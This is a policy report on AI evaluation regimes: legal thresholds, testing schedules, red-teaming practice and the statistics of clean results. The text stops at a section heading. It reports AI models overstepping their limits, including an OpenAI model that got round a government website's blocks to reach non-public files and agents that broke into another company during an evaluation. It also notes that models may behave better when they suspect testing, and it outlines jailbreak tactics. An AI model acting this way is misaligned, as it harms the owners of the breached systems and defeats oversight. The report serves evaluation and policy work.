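# What an AI Evaluation Regime Needs Beyond Red-Teaming

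## What an evaluation regime is and which ones exist

An AI evaluation regime is the set of duties, tests, checks and consequences a society uses to find out whether AI models are safe enough to build and use. The technical work is to test a model and interpret the results correctly. The regime also needs legal and institutional parts: a rule that requires the company to test, someone outside the company to check the work, and consequences when the results are bad.

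The best-known part of an evaluation regime is red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to make it fail. Red-teaming finds flaws, but it does not measure how capable a model is, how it behaves when nobody is attacking it, or what happens at a hospital or power company six months after release. Companies did most of their testing voluntarily until 2025. Since then, the European Union and three American states, among others, have written parts of a regime into law, and more governments are planning one.

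### From training to release

A chatbot is a product built around a model, and regulators mostly worry about the model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set through training. A computer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training then rewards useful answers, working code and refusals of dangerous requests. The organisation that trains the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is called the developer.

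The product adds to the model instructions the user never sees, filters on requests and answers, tools such as web search, and limits on what an account may do. Other companies can build their own products on the same model through a paid connection. A company that puts a model to use is called a deployer. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. In a consumer chat app, the model may refuse to write code that breaks into a server, and if it doesn't refuse, a filter may catch the request. A deployer that connects the same model to a command line, with other instructions and no filter, has a different system with a different risk, and evaluators learn little about that system from testing the chat app.

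Release also usually happens in stages. A company typically starts by using a new model internally to write code and run experiments, which is called internal deployment. It may then give access to a few chosen partners, as Anthropic did with its Claude Mythos model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, only a small group of critical infrastructure companies had access at first, and they reportedly used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. Public release follows, through an app or a paid API, or as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. An open-weight release can't be undone, and anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing requests.

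A model can do harm before it is released, because thieves may copy it or it may misuse the developer's own systems. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment that would regulate the largest developers, therefore also covers models deployed only internally if their capabilities materially exceed those of anything the developer has released.

### What each kind of evidence answers

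The developer of the flaw-finding model wants to know whether it would help criminals attack computers. That involves several questions, and no single method answers them all.

Red-teaming tests whether someone can make the model or its safeguards fail. Testers act as attackers: they pass off a forbidden request as a school exercise, split an attack into harmless-looking pieces, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. The developer can try to fix any weakness they find, but finding none shows only that these testers did not succeed in the time they had.

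A capability test measures what a model can do under favorable conditions, regardless of whether it would agree to help. Testers might take a version that doesn't refuse requests, give it tools and plenty of computing time, and see how far it gets into a practice network. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a dangerous model look safe. Testers can also measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the other resources they have. If a novice would have broken into the practice network anyway with a search engine and a textbook, the model provided no uplift.

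A behaviour test examines what a model tends to do by choice, without an attacker involved. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around the blocks on an Australian government website and reached non-public files, according to the government's account in EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Testers who only imitate criminals could easily miss a tendency like that. To look for it directly, testers can give the model an ordinary task, put a barrier in the way and watch whether it stops. Evaluation awareness complicates these tests, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

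Other evidence comes from outside the laboratory. An impact assessment studies how a system affects people, groups and institutions where it is in use. A large bank could use the flaw-finding model to repair its own software before criminals exploit the flaws, while a rural hospital with one technician might learn of the same flaws and be unable to fix them in time. Experiments on the model alone would not reveal this difference. Usage monitoring collects evidence about what people do with a model after release, such as an account probing thousands of servers in one night. It works only where the developer can see the use, so it doesn't cover a copy of an open-weight model on a private machine.

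An audit checks whether the developer did what it promised. The auditor reads test logs and interviews staff, and may never use the model. For example, an auditor might check whether the cyber tests in the published report took place and whether the testers ran them on the version that customers now use. The Massachusetts amendment would require a yearly audit of the developer's compliance and a separate outside evaluation of how dangerous the models are.

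Policy debates often blur these terms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats outside assessment, evaluation, auditing and verification as closely related practices, and cautions that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends. People also disagree about which risks matter most. If a law requires only "testing", the developer can choose what to test for, and the easiest test to pass may have little to do with the danger.

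### The five elements of a mandate

Good tests protect nobody if a company can skip them or ignore the results. A mandate, meaning a legal duty to evaluate, has to settle five points:

1. Whom does the duty bind?
2. What must they test?
3. Who checks the work?
4. What follows from a bad result?
5. What follows from disobedience?

Many instruments don't cover all of these points. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is a clear example. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyberattack and cyberdefence abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence,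 preclearance or permit. It therefore addresses the first three points at least partly, but attaches no consequence to a bad result or to not participating.

Although access is voluntary, officials might use the review period to extract concessions from developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm also points out that a secret threshold lets the government widen or narrow its review without public notice. Less than two weeks before the signing, Trump had declined to sign an earlier version of the order. The only substantive difference was that the earlier version gave the government 90 days instead of 30.

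The Massachusetts amendment is much fuller. It would apply to large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Independent evaluators would examine those models for each category of catastrophic risk and for their ability to automate AI research. The developer would publish a risk report arguing how dangerous its models are, and the evaluators would publish any disagreement with it. On the fourth point, though, the amendment relies on publicity, since it doesn't make release depend on the evaluators' conclusion.

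This preference for disclosure over permission is deliberate and runs through the American state laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of California's law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that lawmakers risk locking in rules that do not work if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait. California responds by letting companies design their own risk practices, making them disclose the evidence, and giving government bodies the means to verify it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

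This approach has considerable merit, because a legislature that had fixed a list of cyber tests in 2023 would be enforcing an obsolete list today. But publishing a bad result does not by itself stop a release. A customer, a court or a later legislature has to act on it, perhaps within weeks. The EU's AI Act allows more direct intervention, since the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Even Ziosi and co-authors regard California's law as a first step, and want the state to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

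### How red-teaming became the default

The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Computer security firms adopted it for authorised break-ins, and AI companies borrowed it from them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House to put their models through internal and external red-teaming.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 turned the promise into a requirement that developers of the largest models report their red-team results to the federal government. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for such tests. The order defined red-teaming broadly, as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities. A capability test could count under that definition, which probably helps explain why people still use the same word for very different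 kinds of work.

Meanwhile, the companies were writing safety frameworks, which name the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and the protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The frameworks shifted attention from whether testers could trick a model to what the model could do at its best. Each company could rewrite its own framework and judged for itself whether it had complied.

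Trump rescinded the Biden order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal reporting duty. Some federal testing survived. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that grew out of Biden's AI Safety Institute, has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers before release.

Binding requirements came from the EU and US states. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the AI Act requires the most powerful of them to undergo model evaluation, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). California's SB 53 followed in September 2025 and made the voluntary safety framework a legal obligation. New York enacted its RAISE Act that December. Illinois came next, and Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation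 but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Illinois act goes significantly further than the other two state laws because it requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

### Instruments in force and under discussion

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Date | Status |
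|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force from 1 August 2024 | Binding; duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Published 10 July 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, later amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
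| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | In force; voluntary for developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Passed the Senate 24 July 2026 | In negotiation with the House |
| Australian proposal | Announced 10 November 2026 | No bill yet |

Of the instruments in the table, only the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already place binding duties on frontier developers. Many of the substantive duties in Illinois's law begin in 2028, after its effective date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template of definitions, thresholds and structural requirements across the three state laws, so a developer that has prepared for one state has done much of the work for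 the others. Federal policy could still displace these state laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* connects the June order to a December 2025 order on overriding state AI laws, although the June order does not address the subject.

The Massachusetts proposal may not become law. The Senate attached it to an economic development bill, and the House version, which passed 148 to 2, contains no rules on frontier AI. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July and were still negotiating on 3 December. The bill will lapse if it isn't finished by the end of the session on 5 January 2027.

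Australia's plan is newer still and responds to the June intrusion involving a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement that frontier companies operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls through development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. EconoTimes adds that the government has not said how large they would be or when it will introduce the legislation, and that it intends to consult before giving more detail.

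## Deciding which developers, models and moments are covered

Australia's government will have to define "frontier company" before its plan can bind any, and every legislature that regulates frontier AI has to set a similar threshold. A threshold that is too low would put hundreds of harmless models under supervision, while one that is too high would leave out dangerous models. The law must also set when the duty to test begins and how often testing must be repeated.

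Lawmakers can decide whom a law covers based on the computing power used in training, the company's revenue, the model's measured abilities, the number of its users or the kind of use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a draft of California's law, includes criteria that are useful for comparing these options. Under that draft, the Attorney General would have updated the definition of a covered developer by considering whether developers can know before training that the law will apply to them, how simple it is to determine whether it applies, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

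### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once this number passes 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros), and its developer must then evaluate the model and reduce its risks. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at 10^26.

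For a standard language model, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which a computer splits text. The six arises because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

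6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is 3.6 times the EU line and a little over a third of the American one. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow an error of 30% either way, which doesn't change the answer here. The model's design can change it, though, since many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only those enter the formula. If our model activated 40 billion per token, its total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both lines.

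The Commission also accepts an estimate from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Training our model would take about 42 days on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. An outsider who can see the cloud provider's records can compare the two estimates without seeing the model.

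This is a large part of compute's appeal. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, adds that developers can estimate compute before training starts, that compute has historically tracked capability, and that it tracks cost, so the duties fall on companies with money. But the study finds that the link with capability has weakened. Developers now get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer, and they train on text that other models wrote. Better methods also keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability.

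A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. The EU's dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising the threshold as the field advances.

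### Revenue, capability, users and use

The three American state laws apply their heaviest duties only to developers that pass the compute test and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly pass both tests, though developers seldom publish how much compute they use for training. A company whose largest model is the one in our example fails the compute test, whatever its revenue. That company would have full duties in the EU, which has no revenue test.

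A start-up that meets only the compute test faces fewer requirements. In California it must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, but only a large developer must also publish its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, according to Mayer Brown (2025). New York's definition also requires more than $100 million in compute costs, as Levi and colleagues note. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations on the hardware above would cost about $112 million, so the extra condition excludes little for now but will exclude more as computing gets cheaper.

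Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold keeps small firms out, but revenue isn't directly related to danger. A laboratory funded by investors and with no sales could train the most capable model in the world and still not count as a large developer. The California committee recognized part of this problem. Its July 2025 amendments set the revenue threshold at $100 million, a fifth of the final figure. The draft also required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, but barred the office from covering them without a new law.

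Capability is closer to what regulators care about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The EU's legal test is also about capability, since compute only creates a presumption that a model matches the most advanced ones. But a developer has to run the tests to learn whether the law requires it to run them, and a developer that tests carelessly may conclude that it is exempt. Brundage and colleagues also note that a model trained on specialised biological data could be dangerous and still score poorly on general benchmarks, and they suggest adding separate thresholds for particular dangers.

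The number of users matters for harms that grow with scale, such as wrong medical advice or emotional dependence. The AI Act lets the Commission consider this number, and presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model. The number of users would work badly as the main test for catastrophic risks, because it is unknown before release, nobody can count the users of a downloaded model, and one capable attacker is enough to cause a disaster.

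Product rules have traditionally depended on how a product is used, and the EU keeps this approach for AI systems in sensitive roles, such as screening job applicants. A 2025 expert report for California's governor recommended considering use for frontier models too. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, Farella Braun + Martel's summary of the report, gives the example of a small model that helps to design malware, which would attract scrutiny, while a larger one that only analyses business data might not. Regulating by use makes sense for a finished product, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot predict most of its uses, and someone who steals the model will not keep to the approved ones.

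Compute works best as a first filter because developers and regulators can apply it early, but a regulator also needs the power to include models below the threshold and exempt models above it. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and a developer above that line can argue that its model is not among them. The developer must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Even strong safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because the model still has the underlying dangerous abilities. California relies on a yearly review of its definitions, which the state's Department of Technology must begin by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

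### Cheap copies, modified models and internal use

The power to designate matters most for cheap models that match an older frontier model. Whether the law should cover them depends on the purpose of the threshold. If the purpose is to study new abilities first, covering only the current top 10 or 20 models is enough, and last year's abilities can drop out. But a model that could help a novice attack a hospital network does not become harmless because better models exist. By then more companies can build one, and many of them have less experience with safety. The best argument for dropping older abilities is that defenders may have used the intervening year to repair their systems. That argument is weak for biological weapons, where defences take much longer to build.

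Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, further reduces the compute needed for copying. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer of the new model (the student) need not count the compute that trained the original (the parent). It must count the compute used to generate any training text that is not public, including text it discarded. If our 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that takes 8 × 10^23 operations. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on those tokens takes another 1.8 × 10^23. The total is about a tenth of the EU line, although the student may have learned much of what a model far above the line could do. If the developer generated ten times as much text and kept only the best tenth, the total would rise to about 8.2 × 10^24, still below the line.

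In the EU, a company that modifies a model someone else trained normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For our model the cut-off is 1.2 × 10^25. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of 10^25 instead. The Commission concedes that few modifications now qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

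The rule reasonably spares thousands of businesses that adapt a model to their own documents, but it is a poor guide to danger, because training a model to stop refusing requests takes only a tiny fraction of the original compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore pursue a small but dangerous modification if it found out about it. The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), an earlier bill modelled closely on California's law, counts fine-tuning towards a developer's total compute. But it covers only developers who themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass 10^26, so it does not cover a small company that strips the safeguards from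 someone else's model.

Rules can also miss models that a company uses only internally, because many product rules begin when something is offered to customers. The Commission treats a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only writes code for its developer's next model may fall outside that description, even though it may be the most capable model in existence. Internal use can harm outsiders, as when OpenAI agents broke into another company from inside an evaluation in July 2026.

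California covers this stage more directly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the public doesn't see. The July 2025 draft of the bill would have required developers to publish the assessments, but that requirement was later removed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

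### When to test

The earliest useful moment comes before training ends. In the EU, a developer must estimate its compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. This notice gives the regulator time to prepare, but it can't replace a test of the finished model, whose abilities may differ from the forecast.

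Testing before internal deployment is the first chance to catch problems in a finished model before they cause harm. California requires large developers to describe how they review their risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). This leaves developers considerable freedom to decide what counts as extensive use.

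Most laws concentrate on release. The Illinois act requires developers to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as they deploy a model. If the two come out together, outsiders have no time to object before deployment. This may be tolerable for a model offered through a paid API, since the company can withdraw access later. Developers can't recall open weights once they are published, so the evidence has to be complete before release.

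Developers also change models after release. California and Illinois require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and in California each large developer defines that term in its own safety framework. A series of small updates might never trigger a new report, even if together they change the model a lot. The EU treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, and expects the developer to keep assessing the risks throughout. New tools or more computing time per answer can make a system more dangerous without any change to the weights, so a good trigger would include them.

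Scheduled tests catch what the other triggers miss, including gradual change and newly discovered ways of using an old model. Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, and the outside evaluations in the Massachusetts amendment would come every four months, although there is disagreement about who should run them. How often to test depends on how fast models improve. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, reported that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

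| Time between tests | Rise in the best score | Share of the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 14 points | 70% |
| 180 days | 6.9 points | 35% |
| Four months | 4.7 points | 23% |
| Three months | 3.5 points | 18% |

With yearly tests, a company's newest model could be most of a generation ahead of the last one examined. Testing every four months reduces the gap to about a quarter of a generation. These are averages for general ability, and a dangerous skill such as hacking can improve faster. Ability also rises in jumps as new models arrive. If a developer deploys a model the day after a scheduled test, it goes unexamined for four months even on the shorter cycle, unless deployment itself triggers a test. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as a company's governance, extra reviews after releases and serious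 incidents, and automated monitoring of what changes daily.

### The burden on small and open-weight developers

Every additional test costs money, and opponents argue that small companies cannot absorb the cost as easily as large ones. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed California's bill. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, accept that some start-ups might abandon a product because they could not manage even a basic audit.

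*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for each of certain high-risk AI systems. Official figures like this don't cover frontier models, which take much more work to evaluate and require specialist testers and a great deal of computing time.

The main reply is that the thresholds already exclude most small firms. At the chip price assumed earlier, a training run at the EU threshold costs about $11 million, and one at the American threshold costs ten times as much. A $1 million evaluation would add about 9% to the first cost and less than 1% to the second. The objection therefore has some merit against the EU threshold, which more and more mid-sized companies can reach, but very little against the American laws, which have a $500 million revenue test. Raising the EU threshold would help those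 companies, but the Commission would then need to use its power to designate dangerous models below it. Brundage and colleagues also mention letting technically expert regulators grant quick exemptions.

Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, since they may earn little from a model they give away. The EU exempts them from some duties, such as giving the authorities technical documentation and, for developers outside the EU, appointing a representative there. To qualify, they must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Research-only licences do not qualify, nor do licences that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

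The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. This is the right cutoff, because publishing the weights supplies much of the information the paperwork would have contained but does not show that the model is safe. A small open-weight developer with a model that powerful may well need public money or free access to government testers, but excusing it from the tests would leave the public with the same danger.

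## Red-teaming and what its results can prove

Once a law settles who must test and when, developers have to choose their tests, and most start with red-teaming. A red-team exercise can prove that a model or its safeguards fail, but proving that they work is much harder. Fairly simple statistics show how much an exercise that finds no failures can prove.

### How an exercise runs

The organisers first choose a target, which may be the model alone or the whole product with its filters and account limits, and record the exact version. Then they describe who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, examined six exercises, five by AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. Most of the organisers set broad goals, such as bringing out "harmful" behaviour, hoping testers would explore widely. But some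 testers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get.

The next choice is who does the testing and what access they get. To test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models, combined biosecurity specialists with people who know how to attack AI systems. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also switched off some defences so that the team could probe the others separately. Such access helps testers find weaknesses before outsiders do, but an ordinary criminal has none of it, so the testers' success doesn't show how long an outsider would need to get past the safeguards.

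The organisers also decide whether to set a time limit. Crowdworkers usually get a fixed slot, while experts often work without one. Readers of the results need to know whether there was a limit, because finding nothing in an afternoon means much less than finding nothing in a month.

Organisers need a rule for what counts as a failure before testing starts. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Those remaining outputs may count as failures if the rule covers any answer to a forbidden question, but not if the answer must give meaningful help. Computer security is especially hard to score because professionals testing a client's defences do the same things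 as criminals. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authority, which a model usually can't check. It decided to block such requests to Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it trusts.

Testers should also grade the severity of what they find. A jailbreak, a way around a model's safety rules, may work for one question or for a whole class of forbidden requests. Testers call the second kind a universal jailbreak and treat it as far more serious.

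Repair and retesting complete a red-teaming exercise. After an outside jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous exchanges. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence about one technique, but a fuller retest would include attacks that the repair team had never seen and check that the repair doesn't block too many legitimate requests. Feffer and colleagues also want organisers to name who is in charge of the repair and say how they will judge whether it worked.

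### Experts, volunteers and automated attackers

Expert teams can pursue one serious danger in depth and are the natural choice for biological or cyber threats. But they are expensive and small, and their members tend to share a background. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) notes that the more than 50 outside experts who tested GPT-4 came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety (the departments that police online content).

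Public exercises recruit much more widely. Over 2,000 volunteers took part at DEF CON in 2023, including children and people who could not program. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a later pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was open to any adult resident and enrolled 457 people. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant invent facts, and a film guide reveal spoilers. Thirty of the highest scorers formed the pool for a second exercise on office software. Singapore's government ran a separate exercise on cultural bias across nine countries. Volunteers can recognise an insult or a stereotype that an engineer elsewhere would miss. But organisers could not sensibly ask the public to test for pathogen design, because the material testers need for scoring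 is dangerous.

In automated red-teaming, one model attacks another, far more often than people could. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts, half of them from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This reduces the risk that good results show only that Astra learned to resist familiar attackers. OpenAI also used attackers that adapt to the model's replies over several turns. If the attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This test is closer to a real defender's problem than an average over attempts. However, automated testers are limited by their scoring programs. According to Feffer and colleagues, developers train these programs on existing collections of offensive replies, which cover only certain kinds of offence.

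### What a successful attack shows

One reproducible failure refutes a claim that a safeguard cannot fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and add that it uncovers problems nobody had thought to look for. The AI Security Institute says its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

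The institute's test of the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows both the value and the limits of red-teaming. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic use. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably in the same test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so the test proved the original failure but could not show that the repair worked.

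The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is often the most informative result, because testers who persist usually succeed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain malicious requests. UKTN (2025) reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours, and that every system tested remained vulnerable. Protection also varies within a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, a member of the institute's red team said that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The speaker attributed the improvement in safeguards to effort and investment, not to the models' growing ability. A regulator therefore needs a separate result for each danger and cannot assume that a more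 capable model is better protected.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI measured attackers' effort in dollars. It tested four models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

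### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose testers send a model 520 forbidden requests, the number in a widely used public set called AdvBench, and it refuses them all. Let p be the harm rate, here the share of such requests that the model would answer harmfully. If the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the next, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

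(1 − p)^n

To find the highest harm rate that remains reasonably plausible, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p. For small rates the answer is very close to

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. With 520 clean trials, the upper bound is about 0.6%, or one failure in 174 requests. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

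Attackers can try more than once. If the failure rate were at its upper bound of 0.6%, someone who made 400 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. For a catastrophic harm, a regulator might want to rule out a failure rate as low as one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight well-known test sets, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts.

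### The evidential ceiling and the crossing rate

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, also asks how far a result should change someone's mind. The paper compares two hypotheses about a model: that it fails at some worrying rate p, or that it fails at half that rate. A result changes the odds between them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the worrying hypothesis divided by its probability under the safer one. For n clean trials the ratio is

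[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

If the worrying rate is 1%, 520 clean trials give a likelihood ratio of 0.073. Someone who had considered the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the worrying one a probability of only 7%. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. Even the worse model would then fail only about once in 1,000 requests, so 520 requests without a failure are not very surprising.

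The evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an example of the most a developer could feasibly run. With that many trials, a clean result can halve the odds of the worrying hypothesis only if the worrying rate is above roughly 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger test sets. Re-analysing the same answers can't raise the ceiling. A stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline answers as failures can help, because testers then measure a more common event and need fewer trials.

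How much evidence to demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, then under Kaur's rule it should require 915 clean trials for a worrying rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

The crossing rate is the harm rate at which a clean result and a single failure shift the odds by the same amount. For 520 trials it is 0.13%, or about 1 in 750, and doubling the number of trials halves the rate. The table converts Kaur's figures into the probability of the worrying hypothesis, starting from a prior of 50%.

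| Worrying rate | After no failures in 520 trials | After one failure in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |
| 0.001% | 49.9% | 67% |

Above the crossing rate, the clean result is the stronger evidence, and Kaur uses this to answer critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless. The answer is correct for common harms, but the comparison makes the clean result look somewhat better than it should, because in the top two rows a single failure also makes the worrying hypothesis less likely. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 trials, so one failure is fewer than expected. With 520 trials, a single failure counts against the model only when the worrying rate is below about 0.27%.

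The calculation also gives every failure the same weight. A regulator would hardly be reassured that a model failed less often than expected if its one failure was a usable plan for a biological weapon. Kaur deals with this separately, explaining that a reproduced failure proves the model can produce the output, while a clean result gives almost no evidence about whether another method would elicit it.

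### Why an attack's success rate says little

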